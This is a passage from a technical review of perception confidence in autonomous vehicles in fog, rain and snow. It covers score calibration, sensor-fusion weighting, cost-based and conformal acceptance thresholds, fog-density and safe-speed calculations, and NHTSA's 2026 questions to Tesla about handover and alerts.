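Temperature scaling with familiarity beat plain temperature scaling under all five camera corruptions, but it started from a worse position than isotonic regression. In fog it reached 8.1, while plain isotonic regression reached 5.9 (lower is better). For the laser detector in snow, the supplement gives a drop from 14.5 to 7.3, but the 7.3 doesn't fit the printed average over the six laser corruptions. If the other five figures are right, the snow result must be about 14.6, which is no improvement.

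Familiarity did, however, reduce the camera detector's location-aware error (LaECE) under every corruption. In fog, LaECE with isotonic regression fell from 23.8 to 21.8. Familiarity may therefore be a better indicator of how well a box fits than of whether an object is there. The box-position results support this reading. The detectors also estimate how uncertain each box's position is, and the familiarity signal cut the laser detector's error in those estimates from 5.2 to 3.2 in fog and from 4.5 to 2.2 in snow. A planner could use these estimates to leave more room around a car whose position is uncertain.

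The best evidence that a familiarity signal improves confidence calibration comes from an experiment that trained and fitted on real images from Boston and tested on real images from Singapore. Adding the signal to isotonic regression reduced the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) from 5.1 to 3.6. The experiment did not isolate the effect of weather.

A faster version of the method gives further reason to doubt how much the density adds. Replacing the flows with a simpler mixture of bell curves cuts the computing time for 300 queries from 9 milliseconds to 0.6. With this mixture and isotonic regression, the camera detector's D-ECE averages 7.43, almost the same as the 7.45 without any familiarity signal.

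The method is justified in new weather only if familiarity relates to overconfidence there as it does in ordinary scenes. An unfamiliar query in an ordinary scene may belong to an odd object or a spurious box, but in fog it may belong to a real pedestrian who is hard to see. These two cases need opposite corrections, and the sensitivity c fitted on ordinary scenes can't provide both. This may be why the signal failed in simulated fog, although Beemelmanns and colleagues did not test that explanation.

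### Discounting a sensor instead of a score

A vehicle with a second sensor can give less weight to an unreliable camera. Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence does this with the discounting rule described above, which moves part of a source's belief to "don't know". Discounting helps when the vehicle combines two sources using Dempster's rule, which multiplies their beliefs, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

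Suppose that in fog the camera gives a pedestrian a score of 0.2, which counts as 0.8 against. The radar gives a belief of 0.8 that an object is there, with 0.2 undecided. The camera's reliability β is 0.3.

| Treatment of the camera | Camera: for / against / don't know | Combined belief in a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.20 / 0.80 / 0 | 0.56 |
| Shafer's discount | 0.06 / 0.24 / 0.70 | 0.77 |
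| Score multiplied by 0.3 | 0.06 / 0.94 / 0 | 0.24 |

With Shafer's discount, the radar's evidence outweighs the camera's in fog, whereas multiplying the score leaves the camera's evidence outweighing the radar's, which defeats the purpose of the discount. The theory doesn't supply β, so someone has to measure it in the weather concerned or judge it from similar weather. The rule also assumes that the two sensors provide independent evidence.

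Recent fusion networks learn their own weights for the sensors. *RAF* estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the camera image and multiplies the camera's features there by

α + (1 − α)·R, with α = 0.2.

A fully unreliable patch thus keeps 20% of its strength. Nobody can label reliability pixel by pixel, so the researchers label whole images as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked. They train the network on the clean and fully blocked images to recognise where camera features agree with laser and radar features. They then use that agreement as the target for the reliability map.

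The training target mattered a great deal. *RAF* tested the gate on K-Radar, a driving dataset with camera, laser and radar recordings in seven weather conditions. It added a camera to a laser–radar detector called 3D-LRF and measured AP for cars in three dimensions. Without a gate, the camera raised AP from 35.8 to 39.1. With a gate that learned only from detection errors, AP was 33.1, lower than without the camera. With the reliability target and a search that tolerates small misalignments between the sensors, AP reached 43.2.

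When weather blocked the camera completely, the gate kept it from lowering detection accuracy. The laser and radar alone reached an AP of 29.1. Adding the blocked camera without a gate cut this to 18.1, and the gate brought it back to 29.1.

*Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the weather more directly. Its detector keeps three versions of the scene, one from laser, one from radar and one from both together. A small network uses the camera image, the sensor data and a short text description of the scene to set the weight of each version. No weight can fall below 10%. In one example scene in normal weather, the laser version had a weight of 37.9% and the combined version 49.5%. In a heavy snow scene, the weights were 17.3% and 62.1%.

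These shifts make physical sense, but the accuracy figures leave it unclear how much the weather information contributes. The table gives AP on K-Radar as each of the two papers measured it:

| Detector | Measured in | All weather | Fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-LRF | *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing* | 30.0 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Branch routing | *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing* | 43.5 | 63.4 | 33.7 |
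| 3D-LRF | *RAF* | 35.8 | 40.4 | 14.8 |
| 3D-LRF with gated camera | *RAF* | 43.2 | 46.5 | 35.6 |
| L4DR | *RAF* | 53.5 | 73.2 | 37.0 |
| L4DR with gated camera | *RAF* | 57.4 | 79.3 | 37.8 |

L4DR, a laser–radar detector without weather routing, scores higher in all three columns than the detector with weather routing. Comparisons between the two papers are rough, though, because their results for the same detector, 3D-LRF, differ by 8 points in fog and 10 in heavy snow. When Li, Li and colleagues trained their router without weather labels, AP fell only from 43.5 to 43.0. Most of their gain over a single combined version seems to come from having several versions to choose from.

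*SAMFusion* (2025) combines data from an ordinary camera, a gated near-infrared camera, lidar and radar, with weights that depend on distance. This suits fog, which affects distant objects more. *RAF* reports an AP of 36.8 on K-Radar for a reimplementation of SAMFusion without the gated camera, well below L4DR.

K-Radar's training data include all seven conditions, so none of these results shows what happens in weather the network has not seen. Lou, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this earlier in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, where they trained a camera–laser system in clear weather and ran it in real dense fog and snow. They run part of each sensor's detector ten times with random dropout and measure how much the outputs vary. Another network then uses the original scores and these variations to produce new confidence scores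 for both sensors, so the discount is learned and depends on the conditions.

They tested it with two laser detectors, and the table gives AP on objects of moderate difficulty:

| System | Clear | Dense fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 48.0 | 31.9 | 41.1 |
| First detector with adjusted scores | 48.4 | 35.5 | 44.3 |
| Second detector | 43.7 | 27.8 | 40.2 |
| Second detector with adjusted scores | 45.5 | 37.2 | 40.3 |

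The adjustment helped both systems in fog, even though it was trained without any. In snow it helped one and made almost no difference to the other. For the first system, the improvement was consistent across ten repeated runs, which rules out luck in training. But the fog test had only 88 scenes, so the result could still be due to which scenes were chosen.

The method is justified in new weather if outputs vary more when a sensor becomes less reliable, which Lou and colleagues found to be only partly true. In fog, the variation in box position for false alarms rose sharply for the camera but fell slightly for the laser scanner. The repeated runs also slowed the camera detector from about 40 frames per second to 6. Like the other fusion studies, theirs reports AP, which depends only on the order of the scores. Developers would still have to check the new scores' calibration in fog before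 a vehicle could compare them with a fixed threshold.

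## How should the acceptance threshold move with the weather?

How the acceptance threshold should move depends on what the vehicle's maker wants to hold constant. In fog, a vehicle has to lower its threshold to keep finding the same share of objects, but it may have to raise it to keep the same share of its accepted boxes real. The maker can also fix how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss. In tests by Taylor and colleagues, changing the threshold with the weather brought almost no gain when that trade-off was fixed.

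### Why discounting and recall conflict

Discounting scores has the same effect as raising the threshold, which is why it removed the pedestrian detection in the street scene. Detecting the missed cyclist required a lower threshold, which also produced another false alarm.

*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes lowering the threshold on poor images, so that the vehicle is less likely to miss a pedestrian, and raising it on good images to favour precision. The threshold depends on an estimate of how likely the image is to be of good quality.

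Bad weather may also justify a stricter threshold, because it can increase the share of wrong boxes the detector produces. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a laser-scanner detector made of four separately trained networks. It rejects a box when the networks' average confidence is too low. They set the threshold in clear weather so that, averaged over frames, at most 10% of the accepted boxes would be wrong. The share was 9% on other clear frames but 17% in rain. It rose because more of the boxes were wrong before any were rejected (42% in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather), although the networks' confidence separated real boxes from wrong ones as well as before.

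Bringing wrong boxes back down to 10% in rain would take a stricter cut-off, which would also discard more real cars. When Patel and Jung lowered the limit on wrong boxes to 1%, the cut-offs that still met it after a change of conditions kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. They therefore want any such limit paired with a second target for missed objects. Their rain result is tentative because it treats every frame as independent. When they counted whole recorded sequences instead, they had too few to tell whether the clear-weather cut-off failed in rain.

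Whether the vehicle should keep control is a separate decision, and it makes sense to require stronger evidence for it in fog, even if the vehicle accepts boxes at 0.10 instead of 0.25. But the lower threshold must not affect the safety signal used for that decision. In the street scene, lowering the threshold to 0.10 cuts the average score of the accepted boxes from 0.58 to 0.44, although the detector's output before thresholding is unchanged. A signal based on that average would falsely indicate that detection had worsened, so it should use the same cut-off in all weather.

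### The cost rule

Taylor and colleagues weigh the two errors with a single number, λ, the number of false alarms the maker would accept to avoid one miss. Suppose a box has probability p of being real. Keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it adds p misses, which are worth λp false alarms. Keeping the box is the cheaper choice when

1 − p ≤ λp, or equivalently p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

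| λ | Lowest probability worth keeping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 30 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.010 |

Every threshold implies a value of λ, even if nobody chose it. If the scores are calibrated, the Ultralytics default of 0.25 implies that a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm. Tuning a detector for the best F1 implies an even lower λ. Taylor and colleagues calculate that tuning their detector for F1 implies a λ of about 1.8, while tuning it for F2, which gives recall more weight, implies about 6.2.

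The weather does not appear in this rule, so it can change the decision only by changing p. In clear weather, 100 of the 1,000 boxes scoring about 0.10 are real, so keeping them adds 9 false alarms for each miss avoided. The two fogs have identical scores but different ratios. In case A, where the scores stay correct, the ratio is still about 9 (761 false boxes and 85 real ones). In case B, where the scores are too high, it rises to 39 (825 false and 21 real). With λ at 10, the vehicle should keep these boxes in clear weather and in case A, and drop them in case B.

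An accurate discount is therefore compatible with the cost rule. In case B it raises the effective threshold and causes more misses, but preventing those misses would have produced more false detections than the maker was willing to accept in exchange. The same rule lowers the effective threshold where fog makes the scores too low.

The rule does not limit the number of misses. In case A the detector outputs boxes on only 205 real objects, compared with 500 in clear weather, yet the threshold stays the same. If that is too few to drive safely, the vehicle has to slow down or hand over control.

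It is less clear whether λ itself should change with the weather. On a wet road the car needs longer to stop, so detecting a pedestrian late is more dangerous. But braking for a false detection is also more dangerous in fog, when the driver behind can't see far. A maker could more easily justify a different λ for each class, such as 30 for pedestrians and 10 for cars, since the derivation applies to each box separately.

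### Conformal risk control

A maker who wants a limit on misses can use conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a detector's acceptance threshold.

The maker chooses a budget α, the largest acceptable miss fraction, and collects n labelled calibration images. For each image i and threshold τ, L_i(τ) is the share of its objects that have no matching box scoring at least τ. Averaging over the n images gives R(τ). The method then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

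n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, or equivalently R(τ) ≤ α − (1 − α)/n.

With a budget of 20%, the average miss fraction on the calibration images can be at most 0.192 with 100 images and 0.16 with 20. With four images it must be zero. With fewer than four, no threshold qualifies, so the method falls back on the lowest threshold available. A 1% budget needs at least 99 images, even if the detector misses nothing.

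The extra term 1/(n + 1) accounts for the next image from the road. If the maker had labels for that image too, it could choose the highest threshold at which the average miss fraction over all n + 1 images was at most α. If the road image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected miss fraction would equal that average. The maker doesn't have those labels, so the formula uses the worst case, in which the vehicle misses everything in the new image. The resulting threshold is the same or lower, and lowering a threshold never adds misses, so the expected miss fraction is still at most α.

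The argument holds even if the detector is badly calibrated or was trained on images from entirely different weather, as long as the calibration images resemble those on the road. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a network had to list the kinds of object in a photograph. With 4,000 calibration images and a budget of 10%, it missed an average of 9.96% of them over 1,000 random splits of the data.

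However, the last step of the argument fails for quantities that can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter. One example is the share of accepted boxes that are wrong, because a stricter threshold can remove a correct box and keep a wrong one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the error can then exceed the budget by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some such cases, provided that adding or removing one calibration example barely affects the result. The standard method therefore suits a budget for misses but not one for precision.

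The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because it covers the average over many possible calibration sets and road images, not each drive. It counts all objects equally, so if every frame contained nine cars and one pedestrian, a detector could miss every pedestrian and use only half of a 20% miss budget. A maker should set a separate budget for pedestrians.

### What changing the threshold achieved

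Taylor and colleagues first reproduced the method of Andéol and colleagues on everyday photographs. Its threshold step kept 11.5 boxes per image, close to the 11.7 in the original paper. They then applied that step to driving images with a 20% miss budget. They used the YOLOv8x detector as downloaded, without any training on bad weather. They randomly divided the DAWN images, which show real fog, rain, snow and sand, into calibration and test halves 200 times.

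| Test images | Threshold calibrated on | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | All DAWN weather together | 25.1% | – |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| BDD100K, night | The same conditions | Within 20% | 43–117 |

The single threshold went over budget in fog in 98% of the splits. It could still meet the budget across all images because smaller losses in other weather offset those in fog. Calibrating separately for each kind of weather solved this, provided the vehicle can identify the weather.

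At night, finding 80% of the road users meant accepting 117 false alarms per frame. If a night frame contains about 13 road users, like the clear-day frames that Mahin and colleagues took from the same dataset, about 10 of the accepted boxes would be correct, or only about 8%. The vehicle would find one or two more objects per frame than with the clear-day threshold. Later software can discard boxes that don't persist from frame to frame, but it would have to remove a great many. No threshold can meet a miss budget below 11–18%, because the detector never finds that share of the objects.

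Taylor and colleagues then fixed λ instead of the miss budget. Compared with a single threshold, choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather now lowered the cost by 2% at best and raised it by 3% at worst. Both results can be true because the two rules set the threshold differently. At night, the detector finds fewer objects at any given threshold, so a fixed miss budget forces the threshold down to where nearly every additional box is false. The cost rule stops lowering the threshold before that point.

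The best threshold may vary with the weather even when the cost ratio is near 1. Keeping a box near the threshold does about as much harm as dropping it, so a somewhat misplaced threshold does little damage. Fitting a separate threshold for each condition also adds error, because each fit uses fewer images. This may be why some separate thresholds did worse than the shared one.

Taylor and colleagues therefore tried to improve the decision about each box. They trained a model to estimate the probability that a box is real from 68 features, including its score, its size and position, how crowded the scene is, and the detector's internal outputs for that box. The vehicle keeps a box if this probability reaches 1/(1 + λ). Adding the internal outputs to a simpler version of the model reduced the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K but by only 0.5% on DAWN.

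When the maker accepts up to 10 false alarms to avoid one miss (λ = 10), the acceptance threshold is 9.1% confidence. In DAWN fog, 17% of the boxes near that threshold were real, so keeping them adds about 5 false alarms (0.83/0.17) for each miss avoided. That is within the maker's limit, so the vehicle was discarding boxes that it should have kept.

If fog changed the odds of every box by the same factor, that factor gives the size of the correction. Going from a probability of 9.1% to 17% raises the odds from 0.10 to 0.205, a factor of about 2, so the vehicle should lower its threshold in fog from 9.1% to about 4.7%. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.6 instead would be like raising the threshold to 15%, where boxes would have a 27% chance of being real. Though meant as a precaution, this discount would make the vehicle act as if a miss were less than three times as bad as a false alarm.

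This is the best direct evidence on whether to raise or lower a camera detector's threshold in real fog, and it supports lowering the threshold. But fog may not be the only cause of the result, which covers only boxes with scores near one threshold, so high scores in fog may still overstate how likely a detection is to be correct.

In November 2026, Taylor and colleagues still planned to correct the fog probabilities by recalibrating for each condition. They also planned to apply conformal risk control to λ by finding the smallest value that meets the miss budget in each condition. The vehicle would use that value or the maker's own λ, whichever is larger. This would restore a limit on misses, but if meeting the 20% miss budget at night takes a very large λ, the vehicle will again accept dozens of false alarms per frame.

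### Why a foggy drive breaks the guarantee

Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the road image with any calibration image wouldn't change the joint distribution of the data. Weather violates this assumption because it lasts. A vehicle that drives into fog gets thousands of foggy frames in a row rather than a random mixture of conditions.

Suppose that 80% of the calibration images are clear and 20% foggy, and that at the chosen threshold the detector misses 15% of the objects in clear images and 40% in foggy ones. The average miss rate is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.20, exactly the 20% allowed. But during an hour in fog, the detector misses 40% of objects. The guarantee holds for an image drawn at random from the mixture, so it doesn't limit the miss rate in fog alone.

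Persistence also reduces the effective size of the calibration set. Consecutive frames show the same objects in the same fog, so 2,000 frames from 20 drives may contain little more information than 20 independent images. Treating the frames as independent would allow an average miss fraction of up to 0.1996, but treating each drive as one unit lowers that limit to 0.16.

Patel and Jung calculate how much independent data a test needs. To show, with an error probability δ, that an error rate is below α, a tester needs at least

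n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent units, even if none of them contains an error. With α at 1% and δ at 5%, n is 299. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recorded sequences, and only 24 of them are rainy daytime scenes. Their guarantee is stricter than that of conformal risk control, since it has to hold with 95% probability for the data actually collected and not just on average. But frames from one drive are no more independent under either method.

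### Calibrating for changing weather

The most direct remedy is the one Taylor and colleagues tested, a separate threshold for each group of conditions. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove that this keeps the expected error within the allowed limit in every group, as long as images within a group are exchangeable. They also prove that the formula's minimum number of images applies to any fixed rule that uses only that group's images and offers the same guarantee. With fewer images, such a rule must choose the most permissive threshold, even if the calibration images show no misses.

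Conditions also overlap. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and most makers would have few images of snow on a foggy night. To avoid splitting the data so finely, Aldirawi and Guo calibrate each overlapping group separately and accept everything that meets the threshold for any applicable group. For a single detector score, this means using the lower of the fog and night thresholds on a foggy night. The miss fraction then stays within budget over all foggy images and over all night images, but not necessarily over foggy nights, when it may be higher than in either group as a whole.

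A vehicle could also use its lowest threshold in all weather. It would not need a weather label, but it would accept as many false alarms on sunny days as it does in fog.

Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, let the data define the groups. They train a network to predict the highest threshold that would keep each image within the error limit, then use the network's internal features to set the threshold for new images. On medical images of polyps, this found slightly more than the required 90% of the polyp area and raised precision from 0.395 to 0.457, according to Taylor and colleagues' summary. The guarantee covers some changes in how common different kinds of image are, but changing those proportions can't represent fog denser than any in the calibration images. The method also assumes exchangeable data. Driving scenes may be less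 predictable than polyps, since Taylor and colleagues' attempts to choose a threshold for each image failed.

Weighted methods keep all the calibration images but count those that resemble the road more heavily. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give image i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and prove that

expected miss fraction ≤ α + Σ w_i·d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

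Here d_i runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the distribution of the data would change if image i and the road image were swapped. Suppose the vehicle is in fog and has 20 calibration images from the same fog (d = 0) and 80 from clear weather (d = 1). With equal weights, the bound is 0.20 + 80/101 = 0.99, which guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the clear images' weight to 0.1 lowers the bound to 0.48. It returns to 0.20 only if their weight is zero, which means calibrating on the fog images alone.

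In practice nobody knows d_i, so the weights are a matter of judgement, but they can still help. Farinhas and colleagues simulated a data stream whose pattern changed abruptly twice, and set a 20% limit on misses. Standard conformal risk control missed 24.6% on average, and giving older data less weight reduced this to 19.6%. However, the simulation supplied the correct answers for recent data, which a vehicle doesn't have when it enters a fog bank.

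Unlabelled images are enough to adjust the threshold under covariate shift, where fog changes only the mix of images. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each image by how much more common it is on the road than in calibration. This makes the threshold very cautious for images that were rare in calibration. With 100 calibration images whose weights average 1, a 20% miss budget and a road image with a weight of 20, the weighted miss fraction on the calibration images can be at most 0.04. If the road image's weight is above 25, no threshold meets the budget. The covariate shift assumption is also doubtful in thick fog, where the same blank grey image could come from a busy street with a hidden pedestrian or from an empty street.

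Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, make no assumption about how the data change. Their method corrects itself after every step. For an acceptance threshold τ it would be

τ_next = τ − γ·(miss fraction − α),

where γ is a small step size such as 0.05. If the vehicle misses 40% of the objects in a frame and the budget is 20%, the threshold falls by 0.01. Ten such frames, or one second of driving, would take it from 0.25 to 0.15. Feldman and colleagues prove that the average error approaches the budget over time even if conditions change drastically. The proof requires the most permissive setting to bring the error below the budget, which a detector may be unable to do in thick fog. A long-run average can also offset a bad hour in fog with many good hours in clear weather.

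The method also needs the true answer after every step, which is a bigger obstacle on the road. Feldman and colleagues tested it on estimating distances from camera images, where a slower depth sensor supplies the answers later. A vehicle could try something similar by checking earlier frames against a laser scanner, or against objects it recognised once it got closer. But such checks reveal only some of the misses. If the vehicle misses 40% of the objects and its checks reveal a quarter of those misses, the method records a miss fraction of 10%. Because this is well below the 20% budget, the method raises the threshold.

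## What must a vehicle know and do for the signal to make it safer?

A warning about poor perception makes a vehicle safer only if it comes early and leads to something less dangerous than driving on. The vehicle has to recognise the bad weather, know how far away its detector can detect objects in those conditions, and slow down without waiting for the driver. Confidence scores can help it recognise the weather, but they don't provide that distance or a safe speed.

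### Recognising the weather

A separate threshold for each kind of weather works only if the vehicle can tell which kind it is in. Taylor and colleagues used weather labels that came with the images, and their camera-only estimators did not distinguish fog from other weather.

A rough calculation shows how good the recognition has to be. Suppose the threshold for fog misses 19% of objects and the single threshold for all weather misses 25%, which is close to what they measured. If the vehicle recognises a share q of foggy frames and uses the single threshold for the rest, it misses

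19% × q + 25% × (1 − q) = 25% − 6% × q.

To stay within the 20% miss budget, q must be at least 83%. Errors matter less if they occur only in thin fog, where the detector misses fewer objects, and more if the vehicle mistakes a foggy night for a clear one.

Other instruments can help, but none directly measures how well the camera's detector is working. A rain sensor on the windscreen detects water on the glass, so it reacts to spray from a lorry and may not react to fog. A laser scanner picks up faint echoes from droplets in the air, although the same droplets shorten its range. A weather service can warn a vehicle before it reaches fog, but it may miss a fog bank smaller than the gap between two weather stations. A maker would have to check any of these against its own detector's performance, because even perfect rain measurements can be a poor guide to how many pedestrians the camera misses.

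The vehicle could also skip the name of the weather and estimate the density of the fog. In the Koschmieder model, the fog adds the same brightness to everything at a given distance d. Subtracting the brightness of the road from that of a lane marking beside it cancels this addition, leaving a difference C that shrinks as e^(−βd). Two such measurements, at distances d₁ and d₂, give the density:

β = ln(C₁ / C₂) / (d₂ − d₁).

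If the brightness difference between the road and its markings is 40 grey levels at 20 metres and 16 at 40 metres, the fog's extinction coefficient β is ln(2.5)/20, or about 0.046 per metre. This method needs visible markings and even light, so it would fail on a snow-covered road and probably at night, when headlights light the fog unevenly.

### From simulator settings to metres

An estimate of density is useful only if the maker's tests use the same unit. Pettersen and Zhu want their tests to show when automated systems "should be restricted or disengaged", but the tests' strength settings have no physical unit, and no instrument on a vehicle measures a setting such as "fog 54%". They also note that few governments specify how well a detector must perform in different weather, so makers generally can't take a limit from regulations either.

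The artificial fog of Li and colleagues is easier to convert because it follows a formula. At strength s, the share of light that reaches the camera from a distance of d metres is

t = e^(−0.06·s·d),

so the density β, also called the extinction coefficient, is 0.06·s per metre. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Setting e^(−βV) to 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β.

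| Fog strength s | β per metre | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.0075 | 400 m |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 200 m |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 100 m |
| 0.75 | 0.045 | 67 m |
| 1 | 0.06 | 50 m |

Equal steps in fog strength produce very unequal steps in visibility. Five of the eight foggy levels in the tests have a visibility of 100 metres or less. None falls between 400 metres and clear air, although meteorologists call it fog once visibility drops below a kilometre. This may be the wrong range to leave untested, since thin fog is where a fast vehicle first has to decide whether to slow down.

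The conversion also makes simulators comparable. The densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes has a visibility of about 150 metres, or a strength of only 0.33 on Li and colleagues' scale. If *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* uses the same definition of visibility, its 30-metre fog would have a strength of 1.67, which is above the scale's maximum.

However, if an instrument's maker defines visibility by a remaining contrast of 2% instead of 5%, the fog at full strength has a visibility of 65 metres, not 50. The rendering also adds error because Li and colleagues estimate the distance of each pixel from a single photograph. If those estimates are 20% too short, the fog at half strength actually has a visibility of 125 metres.

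Rain and darkness are harder to convert to physical units. Li and colleagues make rain heavier by adding streaks from a fixed pool, and the number of streaks does not give a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. One of their failure cases for YOLO11s combined fog at half strength with the darkest setting. We can convert that fog to a visibility of 100 metres, but we cannot convert the darkness to any unit that a light sensor could measure.

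Detection range also differs from visibility. A detector that needs 20% of the original contrast to find a car can detect one only up to ln(5)/0.06, or 27 metres, away in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. It may need to be closer still to tell a cyclist from a signpost. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA therefore asked for both the distance at which the system can detect an object and the distance at which it can classify it. It requested these figures for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility range or fog density to which they apply.

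### How fast can the vehicle go?

A vehicle that can see D metres ahead can stop for a stationary object only if its reaction distance and braking distance together are no longer than D. With speed v, reaction time r and braking a, this means

v·r + v²/(2a) ≤ D, or v ≤ √(a²r² + 2aD) − a·r.

With a detection range of 50 metres, a one-second reaction and braking at 5 m/s², the highest safe speed is 17.9 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The table shows how this speed changes with a slower reaction or on a slippery road, where the vehicle might brake at only 3 m/s².

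| Detection range | 1 s, 5 m/s² | 1 s, 3 m/s² | 3 s, 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 42 km/h | 35 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 50 m | 64 km/h | 52 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 100 m | 97 km/h | 78 km/h | 72 km/h |

These speeds are calculated for a stationary obstacle. The safe speed is lower on a narrow road because an oncoming car in the same lane covers part of the distance.

The choice of D matters more than the braking figures. The maximum detection distance that NHTSA asked about is too optimistic a value for D, because a detector may occasionally find a lorry at that distance but usually miss a child at half of it. A maker should use the distance by which the detector has found nearly all pedestrians, which takes labelled data to measure. In the heavy rain simulated in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, confidence was high enough only within about 11.5 metres, so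 a vehicle with the one-second reaction and 5 m/s² braking used above would have to drive at about 25 km/h.

When the signal lowers confidence in the whole scene, the most natural response is to slow down. This removes no detections, so it avoids the main drawback of lowering individual scores. Slowing down unnecessarily usually does little harm, but a vehicle that drops to 40 km/h on a foggy motorway where everyone else is doing 100 becomes an obstacle.

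Other sensors may allow a higher speed, but only if they extend the detection range for every kind of object the vehicle is likely to meet. Suppose that in fog a radar detects cars at 100 metres, while only the camera detects pedestrians, at 50 metres. On a motorway, the vehicle might reasonably set its speed by the radar's range. On a street with pedestrians, it still has to keep to 64 km/h or less.

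### Smoothing, delay and false alarms

Single frames are too noisy to act on, so a vehicle has to smooth its signal over time. A simple way is to keep a running value m and update it with each new frame's signal x:

m_new = (1 − k)·m_old + k·x.

A smaller k makes the value steadier but slower to react. Suppose the signal is 1 in clear air and drops to 0.3 when the vehicle drives into fog, with an alarm set at 0.5. The two settings below behave very differently at ten frames per second and 90 km/h. The noise figures hold if errors in successive frames are independent.

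| k | Noise that remains | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 1.2 s | 30 m |
| 0.02 | 10% | 6.2 s | 155 m |

In practice, errors in successive frames are correlated, so the slower setting would remove less noise than this and still add the full delay. Long smoothing therefore seems a poor choice when a vehicle enters fog. It makes more sense when the vehicle leaves fog, because reacting late then only means driving slowly for a few more seconds. For instance, the vehicle could slow down as soon as visibility falls below 100 metres but speed up again only after visibility has stayed above 150 metres for half a minute. Using two limits also stops the vehicle from repeatedly slowing down and speeding up in patchy fog.

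Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if dangerous fog is rare. In 10,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them in such fog, a monitor that catches 95% of the foggy minutes and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others produces 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If the driver has to take over at every alarm, about two out of three takeovers are unnecessary, and drivers are likely to stop taking the alarms seriously. The same monitor may be acceptable if an alarm only slows the car slightly. The required accuracy therefore depends on the response, and a maker can use a sensitive trigger for slowing down and a stricter one for handing control to the driver.

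In a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off. The questions cover every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause in poor visibility, and whether these changes made the system miss more real hazards. The same day, NHTSA closed an older evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The closure fits the view that a false alarm is usually much less harmful than a miss, but it is weak evidence about fog, where the driver behind has less time to react to needless braking.

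### Handing over to a driver, or stopping

A handover takes time, and the vehicle must still be driven until it is complete. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 90 km/h enters fog with 50 metres of visibility. It takes 1.2 seconds to recognise the fog and 0.8 seconds to alert the driver, who needs 6 seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control. The vehicle covers 200 metres in those 8 seconds, four times the visible distance, so a handover can't protect against an object that is already hidden in the fog. If the vehicle instead brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment it recognises the fog, it slows to the safe speed of 64 km/h in 3.6 seconds, before the driver has taken over.

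NHTSA asked Tesla to time each step of this sequence separately and to say whether the car brakes or steers before the system disengages. A total would not be enough, because it would combine any delay before the alert, which leaves the driver less time to respond, with the time the driver has after it.

The example assumes six seconds, but the real figure depends on what the driver is doing. NHTSA's letter quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, that could encourage drivers to look away. When a user asked whether the latest version allowed texting at the wheel, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Other posts say the system "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes these statements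 has little reason to watch the road more closely when fog appears.

The form of the alert matters too. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and has requested any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. A driver who is looking elsewhere will notice a silent message later than one with a chime, though the change may be a sensible response to frequent false alarms.

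If nobody takes over, the vehicle can stop, but stopping has its own dangers. Two fatal crashes in the United States involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public record does not establish whether weather or poor perception contributed.

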